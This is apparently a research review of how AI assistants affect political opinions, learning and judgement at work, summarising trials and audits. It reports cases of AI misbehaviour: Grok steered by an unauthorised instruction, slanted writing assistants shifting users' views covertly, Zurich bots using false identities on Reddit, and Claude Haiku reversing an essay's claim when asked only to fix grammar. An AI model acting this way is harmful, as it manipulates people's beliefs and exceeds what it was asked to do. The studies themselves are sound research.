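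MIT researchers auditing chatbots' election answers told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Crude steering and quieter kinds

The best-known case of somebody steering an assistant's political answers is from May 2025, when Grok made claims about South Africa. Users noticed at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the standing instructions that Grok receives with every conversation, and promised to publish those instructions in future.

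The episode shows that someone inside a company can redirect an assistant for large numbers of users by editing a few lines of text. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, since people caught it only because the instruction was clumsy. In the stealth trial, where the assistant mentioned basic income only when it was relevant, users' ratings of its bias barely rose. No published study appears to have measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's beliefs.

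Outsiders can also influence an assistant through the material it learns from and cites. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the Chinese-language press, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns have begun to write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Neither method requires access to the company or produces an answer that looks out of place.

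### Why none of this shows changed minds

Usage records show what people asked, but not what they believed beforehand or how they voted. Audits examine answers that voters may never have read or acted on. An error rate of 13.9% is therefore not enough to establish whether the errors misled few people or many.

Surveys can ask people whether a chatbot influenced them, but the answers are hard to interpret. In the British survey, 40% of those who had used a chatbot for political information felt it had affected their voting intentions, and most of them said it had encouraged them to vote. Someone who already means to vote has more reason to look up the candidates, so the intention may have come first. People can also fail to notice an influence, as most participants did in the experiments with slanted search rankings.

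Comparing how chatbot users and non-users vote would not show whether chatbots change votes. Users are younger and less likely to be white, and would vote differently from non-users even if chatbots did not exist.

The usage data support one causal estimate, of how elections affect the use of assistants. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held theirs later. The primaries raised the political share of conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small number, but only two of the 210 subjects tested rose more in those states. Voters evidently go to assistants for information when they have a choice to make, but the data don't measure how that information affects the choice.

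### The dispute over influence in the world

Economists and forecasters have looked for signs of AI persuasion in real-world politics. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, campaigns and governments would be using it with visible effects, and finds no sign that they are.

Campaigns in the midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican advertising had caused a late swing, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

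This is weak evidence about assistants because an AI-generated advertisement is a static message, and the survey experiments found that conversation had a larger effect than static messages. A four-point polling error would also hide a small effect. If the advertisements had won the Republicans half a point, the error would have been four and a half points without them, but nobody could have known that from the polls and the result.

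Text messages are a closer test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose AI agents can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day, sometimes to try to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Even if the conversation had moved everyone who replied by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across all the voters targeted would have been 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points.

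That result supports Simon's argument about attention. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is far smaller than one would expect from a technology that can produce arguments for almost nothing.

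Tadepalli's other evidence comes from foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But the report included only operations that OpenAI had caught, and one that drew real supporters and hid its use of AI would be less likely to appear in such a report.

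*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion less confidently. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, well below what the contests with debaters and canvassers suggest. This estimate gives more weight to a general impression of the world than to the experiments. Linch concedes that persuasion is harder to measure than AI's ability in mathematics or hacking.

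The article includes one case that is awkward for the sceptics. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts changed more minds than 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. No ethics board would normally allow this, so survey experiments that forbid such tactics could understate how persuasive an unscrupulous operator might be. However, everyone on the forum had already agreed to listen, so the case does not solve the problem of attention that Simon raises.

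The less likely researchers are to detect influence, the less their failure to find it proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI persuasion affected an election. If researchers would detect a real effect nine times out of ten, finding nothing should lower that person's estimate to about 9%. If they would detect it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 47%.

Tadepalli's evidence counts heavily against a swing of several points in a national election, because campaigns, pollsters and journalists were all looking for an explanation of the result, and the party that spent most on AI advertising lost. It is much weaker evidence against a shift of half a point. The companies hold the conversation records, outside researchers mostly see totals, and neither group can match what people asked to how they voted.

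AI assistants may be most likely to influence voters in low-profile contests, where their influence would also be hardest to detect. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters usually know little about these low-profile contests, and in the experiments on search rankings and summaries, people who knew little changed their views most. Pollsters seldom survey a race for county judge, so if assistants did sway one, there would usually be no forecast to compare with the result.

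## Learning with assistants

Arguments tend to change people's views more when they know little about the subject. An assistant that changes how much its users learn could therefore affect how they form beliefs later, even if it never argues for anything. Most of the evidence on how assistants affect learning comes from education, where researchers test what students know when they no longer have the tool.

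### Two predictions about effort

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as recalling, comparing or drafting, to a tool. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting*, point out that search engines had already led people to remember where to find information instead of the information itself. An assistant also chooses and combines sources, which people using a search engine do themselves. If doing this work is what makes people retain what they learn, those who skip it should end up with shallower knowledge.

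The rival prediction is that students will learn more from an hour of study with an assistant because, like a private tutor, it can explain a hard idea again in different words and answer their exact questions.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combines both predictions in a model of a student who has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. If the student uses AI as a tutor, the student learns more from each minute of reading and searching, and so does more of both. If AI writes the essay, a good essay no longer depends on the student's work, so the student puts less effort into reading and writing. Whether the student learns more overall depends on which effect is larger.

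### A timed assignment with and without AI

Contractor and Reyes tested this with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About half the students, chosen at random, could use AI as well as ordinary websites, and the rest could use only the websites. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, almost always choosing ChatGPT.

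Everyone then took a short test without any help. A week later, they returned to take a longer test and write a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests. The table shows the effect of being allowed to use AI in the first session.

| Outcome | Effect, in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, same day | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Essay, written with AI if allowed | 0.34 | 0.024 |
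| Knowledge test, one week later | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay, one week later and unaided | 0.24 | 0.083 |

The gain after a week is less certain than the immediate one. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes estimated it at 5.1 percentage points, about three-quarters of the immediate gain. In their October revision, they lowered the estimate to 3.9 points, just over half of the immediate gain.

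The immediate gain may also be partly due to cheating. The share of students who admitted using forbidden help on the first test was 9.6 percentage points higher in the AI group, and excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any cheating on the second test, so cheating is less likely to have affected that result, though the estimate is less precise.

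The second essay is the best evidence on whether students could argue well without AI. Those who had used AI a week earlier scored higher on all five aspects graders rated, with the largest gain in use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot with a search engine, which found no significant difference in critical reasoning. Both groups also rated their own knowledge about equally, so AI did not inflate students' sense of what they knew.

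The results seem to depend on how students used AI. Those who had it write for them produced much better essays than the control group in the first session (1.50 SD), but this advantage was gone a week later. Students who mainly asked for explanations were still ahead on the knowledge test. However, only seven students had AI write for them, and they were not assigned to do so. The classification is also unstable. In the July version, a language model classified 32% of AI users as having the work done for them, while in the October version a research assistant put the figure at 9%.

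The experiment also kept study time nearly equal, at about 33 minutes for each group. At home, students can use AI to finish sooner and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

### The same facts as a summary or as links

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found less favourable results in seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants looked up a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, wrote advice about it for a friend, and said how much they had learned. Chatbot users consistently came away with shallower knowledge. The researchers judged depth from participants' self-reports, ratings by human judges and text-analysis software, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel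 easy — but it’s shallow*.

In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the writers' advice without knowing which tool each writer had used. They found advice based on chatbot answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025).

In some of the experiments, Melumad and Yun gave both groups identical facts to check whether the chatbot had simply supplied fewer or worse ones, and the difference remained. Yun, who teaches at NMSU, told the university that search makes people compare sources and combine the information themselves, whereas an assistant combines it for them. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found similar results in an earlier experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost*. They had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with ChatGPT or Google, and found that ChatGPT reduced the students' mental effort but also the depth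 of their research.

Even when the facts are identical, someone who opens several links may spend longer with them than someone who reads one summary, and that alone could produce richer advice. The measures also cover only what people wrote and felt they had learned, not what they still knew a week later. BallotBot's users and readers of the official voter guide scored about the same after a week, so an early difference between formats may not last.

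A difference in incentives may explain why Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. Their students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays, whereas the pay in Melumad and Yun's experiments did not depend on the quality of the advice, according to PsyPost. People who gain nothing from learning have more reason to accept the first summary they get.

The Middlebury students could also use AI and ordinary websites together. The share of time spent reading and searching was 4.4 percentage points higher among students with access to AI than among the others, and the share spent writing was lower. An assistant may therefore help when people use it alongside their own research and do harm when they use it instead.

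### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal and colleagues compared the two tools over a longer period and outside a laboratory. They randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google Search, for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. Participants then wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. The Google group added "-ai" to each search to remove the AI summary.

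Google users scored an average of 12.86 points on the final test, and ChatGPT users scored 11.62. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but it could easily be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.069 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a conventional two-sided test would give about 0.14. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, compared with 21 of the 40 assigned to Google, so those who finished may also have differed between the groups.

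Mittal and colleagues emphasise two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. On a question about reading a nutrition label, 95% of Google users and 57% of ChatGPT users answered correctly. On a question about animal and plant protein, 57% of Google users and 21% of ChatGPT users did. But the researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither difference would be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Some ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had not seen any real labels, which may explain the gap on the label question.

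The diaries are more informative about how people searched. The table shows the share of entries that mentioned each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checked a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |
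| Took away a product such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

Some ChatGPT users wrote that they had less control over what they read. One preferred to find their own sources and decide how much detail to read. Others were glad of the help, and one planned to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans because making them had always felt overwhelming. In both groups, nearly nine in ten entries described a satisfactory end to the search, so the loss of control did not leave most people dissatisfied.

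These percentages come from 35 people who each wrote several entries, and the researchers caution against treating the figures as precise measurements. The first row still matters for belief because Leung and Urminsky found that narrow questions produce answers that support what the user already thinks. The rows on credibility and checking suggest that people may also notice fewer errors when an assistant chooses the material for them.

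### A plain tutor and a guarded one

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested offloading directly in an experiment that Contractor and Reyes summarise. In it, 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or without AI. The students then took an exam unaided.

Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group but scored 0.19 SD lower on the exam. Those with the guarded tutor scored almost the same as the control group (−0.01 SD), so the restrictions prevented the harm, but students learned no more with the tutor than by practising without it. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is better evidence that taking answers from AI reduces learning than the Middlebury comparison between types of user.

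Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including their own, that steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher afterwards. In the fifth, learners who used a programming tutor with guardrails learned no more than those who used ChatGPT. In the sixth, learners given written advice on using the tool well pasted in questions less often, but their exam scores did not improve.

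Across 14 randomised trials comparing students who had AI with students who didn't, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD (0.08 to 0.29) on tests taken without AI. *The calculator analogy* reports that four reviews from 2025 found moderate to large gains, but it treats such findings as provisional. Contractor and Reyes's average may be smaller because it excludes tests that students took with AI.

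### Brain activity during essay writing

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct sign of offloading by recording electrical activity in the brains of a small group of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that people who wrote with ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing and were worse at recalling their own arguments.

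The study cannot support the conclusion that AI damages thinking, though it is often cited as evidence for it. Brain connectivity would be expected to weaken during any task that a tool makes easier, and this does not show a lasting change in the brain. Some differences in connectivity would also appear by chance, because the study had few participants and many possible connections between brain regions to compare. The poor recall has a simple explanation too, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. The recall result is still more useful for questions about belief, because someone who cannot remember the argument in their own essay will struggle to defend it.

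### Evidence from a term or longer

Few randomised trials have lasted as long as a school term. The longest of the 2026 trials that Contractor and Reyes include took place in Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test they took unaided. These students used a teaching product in class, so the result may not apply to students who use a general assistant alone at home.

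Strömberg and colleagues studied how students use AI when nobody supervises them. They followed 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county over 30 months, during which the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. The researchers compared how scores changed among students who started using AI with how they changed among students who never did:

effect = (users' score after − before) − (non-users' score after − before)

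Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a harder exam. Six months after they started, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%, while non-users' scores had barely changed. The losses were largest in social science subjects, particularly politics and geography, where they averaged 27%.

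About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that they had probably let AI do it. The losses were concentrated among these students, while AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little. This matches the experiments in which whether people learned depended on how they used AI.

The size of the effect should be treated with more caution because the students chose whether and when to start using AI. Someone who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had followed almost identical paths beforehand, and that a drop of 20% in six months was extremely rare among students who did not use AI, even in the years when hardly anyone used it. This makes a loss of interest a less likely explanation, though the start dates come from the students'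 own memories.

Estimates for the high-stakes entrance exams are weaker. The losses of 18% and 24% apply to a small group of early users who had used AI for at least two years. Among all students who had started using AI by June 2025, the average loss was 5% to 7%.

Other long-run records show a similar pattern without establishing its cause. *Argus* (2026), which scores homework for signs of AI-generated work, found that students with the lowest AI scores averaged 73.6% in exams, compared with 42.5% for those with scores above 50, but weaker students may rely on AI more. FutureEd describes nearly three years of mathematics data in which students' behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to AI, and did not change under supervision. This is harder to explain by ability alone.

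Material that experts have checked may work better. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compared cohorts from before and after a university course introduced expert-verified, AI-written study materials. More students reached an important grade boundary afterwards, but the rise in the average depended on the lowest-scoring students in the earlier cohort.

### From weaker learning to greater persuadability

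The argument that assistants leave people with less knowledge and so make them easier to persuade has several steps, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People hand over work they would otherwise do themselves | Chat logs, diaries and homework times |
| They learn less as a result | Randomised trials, with gains as well as losses |
| The difference lasts | About a week in trials; up to two years in school records |
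| People who know less are easier to persuade | Comparisons between people who already differed in knowledge |
| Learning through an assistant makes people easier to persuade | No direct test |

The experiments on search rankings and ranked-choice voting give the fourth step some support, because people who already knew the subject were harder to sway. But such people usually also care more about the subject and hold firmer opinions, which could equally explain their resistance. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group of participants about a subject and then try to persuade all the participants.

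Even if knowledge does protect people, the differences in learning may be too small to matter much. Suppose someone's opinion is the average of all the facts they remember, each with equal weight, and a message then gives them new facts that all point the other way. Their opinion moves this far towards the message:

shift = new facts ÷ (remembered facts + new facts)

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI answered five of ten questions correctly a week later. If each correct answer represents one remembered fact, a message with two new facts would move these students 2 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 29% of the way toward its position. Students with AI answered about 5.4 questions correctly and would move 27% of the way. A student who had lost a fifth of their knowledge, as in the Chinese monthly exams, would remember four facts and move 33% of the way. A message that shifts a student without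 AI by 10 points would therefore shift a student with AI by about 9.5 points and the student who had lost a fifth of their knowledge by about 11.7. Real opinions depend on much more than a count of facts, but the calculation shows that a modest loss of knowledge need not make people much more persuadable.

It also shows that the effect could run in either direction. Students who use an assistant to understand a subject should become slightly harder to persuade about it, while those who have the assistant do their homework should become slightly easier to persuade. Being easier to persuade isn't always harmful, because it would also make a student more open to accurate corrections.

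Knowledge is also specific to a topic, so someone who remembers less about CRISPR is not obviously more vulnerable to an argument about immigration. Losing a general habit, such as comparing sources, could have wider effects, and the nutrition diaries contain some hint of such a loss. But the diaries describe what people did while using their assigned tool. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT users later checked fewer claims elsewhere.

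Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could have people learn about an unfamiliar policy through either an assistant or a search engine, test their knowledge a few weeks later, and then show both groups a persuasive message in either an accurate or a misleading version. Using both versions would help distinguish people who have become more gullible from people who are more willing to learn. Contractor and Reyes's experiment included random assignment and a delayed test, but it did not measure attitudes or include a persuasive message.

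## Assistants at work and the possible effects of long use

At work, people mostly use assistants to draft, edit and look things up, and any change in their opinions is a by-product. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence while writing about a policy is trying to finish the text and may not judge the sentence as an argument.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to demonstrate this on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a reply of at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested the next sentence or two in grey, and they could accept the words one at a time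 or keep typing. These participants were split into two groups, and a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group and that it is bad when assisting the other.

Participants with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. People who rushed were more affected, but the slant still showed in posts that took four to six minutes.

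Participants' own attitudes shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, slightly less than the one-sided AI summaries tested by Xu and colleagues did.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among those it agreed with, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. Between a fifth and a third thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

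When participants argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions tended to follow their view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to maintain the slant. An ordinary writing assistant has no such instruction and would probably suggest text that agrees with a writer who already has a clear view.

### Ignored suggestions and failed warnings

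Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes two further experiments, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments first. On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.25 points, that is a little under 0.4 SD.

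The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list, although the list contained the same arguments. Writers see a suggestion when they are looking for the next thing to write, but they can skim a list and then write what they had already planned. The list of facts given out after the two shootings had a similarly weak effect.

Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position, and the comparison understates how far they moved.

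Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People might adjust their attitude to match what they have written, or infer their attitude from it, or the suggestions might make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The last explanation best fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had no suggested text to match their attitude to. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with inline suggestions, also found that suggestions influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next, though it did not test cause and effect.

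The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's slant among people who had the slanted assistant, but not among those without it. Across the experiments, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

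Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning weakened an assistant's influence, and people who saw it argued back more. The general warning may have failed with writers because they have no one to argue with when a suggestion appears in their own text. As a precaution, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied these writing suggestions, writes down his thoughts before turning to AI.

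A slanted writing assistant also avoids the main obstacle in the stealth trial on basic income, where the subject seldom came up, because its suggestions always concern whatever the user is writing about. Nobody has yet measured whether the resulting shift in opinion lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

### When workers check the output

Suggestions and answers should do less harm if people check them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for real examples of this use. Participants gave 936 examples and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking included refining a prompt, testing whether code ran, and comparing an answer with an outside source.

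People were less likely to report critical thinking when they trusted the AI with the task. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). For example, a 75% chance would fall to 60%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

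Some participants said they didn't check the AI's output because they considered the task trivial, and others said they lacked the time or knowledge. One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the result. Lack of knowledge is the harder problem for beliefs, because people who ask about an unfamiliar subject are the least able to spot a mistake.

Surveys like this can show what people remember doing and how they explain it, but not whether AI made anyone less critical, because the same people did not describe comparable tasks done without it. The link with confidence could also be sensible behaviour, since someone who has found an assistant reliable at correcting grammar has less reason to check its corrections. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, and that the analysis does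 not establish cause. Self-reports also can't count the errors that people failed to notice, but researchers can measure this in experiments by planting errors and recording who catches them.

### Professionals given wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points (8 to 20). If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

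Part of that loss may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations. A third group working without AI would separate the two effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows the effect of bad advice more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

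However, professionals do not always follow an assistant's recommendations. In an earlier trial summarised in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. If the physicians had always followed it, they should have done about as well as it did. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the AI's recommendation slightly less weight than their own first assessment and relied on it more under time pressure.

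In ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable effect on doctors' decisions. An algorithm could not reliably tell which doctors' notes came from consultations assisted by a chatbot. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the test would probably miss an occasional chatbot mistake that a doctor accepted.

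Warnings about specific answers may work where general warnings about bias fail. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light showing how accurate three other AI models rated the recommendation. Their scores were 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the other half's. The light showed them which answers to doubt, but it works only if the other models do not make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

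Many judgements at work concern the future, so experts can't mark them against known answers as they can with medical cases. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked with colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The change in optimism is a firmer result than the change in accuracy, because all the forecasts concerned one company and a single rise in its share price could have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate.

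### Whether texts and opinions grow more alike

If many people consult the same few models, their work could become more similar even as each person's improves. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes creative tasks in which raters judged ideas from people using ChatGPT to be more creative. But in the most extreme case, designing a toy, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without AI. The review also describes 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar openings. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that ideas written by AI models alone were also less varied than people's.

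People who write in similar styles do not necessarily hold similar beliefs. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study of 880,000 texts in which Sourati and colleagues found that AI made style more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that AI revision can also change meaning. They had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, in this case in favour of self-driving cars. The similarity measure does not fully separate style from meaning, so part of that movement is style.

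In one example, a student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it removed the word "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. A writer who skims such an edit could publish a claim they do not believe.

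The same team randomly assigned 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, with or without access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users, who had the model write much of their essay, than among people without AI. But participants with access chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them. The researchers classified the essays and not the writers' opinions, so the result does not show that anyone became more neutral.

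Abdulhai and colleagues also examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed to AI. The reviews attributed to AI gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Differences between papers cannot explain this, but reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be more lenient anyway. Because a review is itself a judgement, the AI-written text could affect which research gets published, whatever the reviewer privately believed.

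Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on agreeable advice provides the best evidence that people's choices converge. Participants' guesses about what others would choose also moved 0.11 SD closer together, which suggests that participants treated the assistant as a guide to other people's choices. Using an assistant might therefore create some of the social pressure that comes from believing a view is common.

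There is much less evidence on how opinions spread through groups. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a network of people and AI models appeared to reach agreement faster than networks of only people or only models, and negative opinions died out. However, the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so chance could explain the difference.

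Beliefs also converge when people replace different mistakes with the same correct answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant did improve accuracy. Convergence is therefore not harmful in itself, but when millions of users share a mistake, fewer people are in a position to correct it.

### Whether small effects add up

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that even a small, systematic bias can influence how people see social groups when AI repeats it in billions of interactions. Naaman made a similar point about elections, telling Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change a result. Reaching more people changes more minds without increasing the average effect on each user. That effect can grow only over time, and only to the extent that earlier changes persist.

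If an assistant pushes someone's views by d each month, and a fraction r of the accumulated change survives to the next, then

total after n months = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

which approaches d ÷ (1 − r). The table gives the total for an invented push of 0.03 SD a month.

| Time in use | 40% survives each month (r = 0.4) | 90% survives each month (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
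| Two months | 0.04 SD | 0.06 SD |
| One year | 0.05 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Eventual limit | 0.05 SD | 0.30 SD |

After two months, the totals differ by 0.015 SD. A simple comparison of two groups of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so it could not detect this difference. The trial on basic income found no growing effects over eight weeks, which is therefore compatible with either column. After a year, the difference would be about 0.17 SD, which a trial of that size could detect.

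The best evidence on how long belief changes last comes from conversations meant to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, which matches the middle column. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months, but in their later contest with debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The experiments differed, but together they suggest that most of a change fades quickly and a small part lasts.

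That small part could matter over a long period. If 15% of each monthly push lasted permanently and 40% survived the first month, the total after a year would be about 0.09 SD instead of 0.05. It would then keep rising by about 0.05 SD a year. This calculation is only illustrative, and nobody has measured how long the shifts from writing suggestions last.

The model also assumes that the twelfth exposure has as much effect as the first, but repeating an argument may do little to sway someone who has already heard it many times. In some tasks, repeated exposure can instead strengthen the effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer on each of 300 trials. They changed about a third of the answers that the AI disagreed with, and their own judgements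 became more biased. But few people have firm prior views about a set of faces, and the experiment did not follow anyone over months of ordinary life.

With r = 0.9, the monthly pushes must also keep going in the same direction to total 0.30 SD. Companies replace their models often, and a new model may slant differently. If each month's push were equally likely to go either way, the typical total would be about 0.07 SD.

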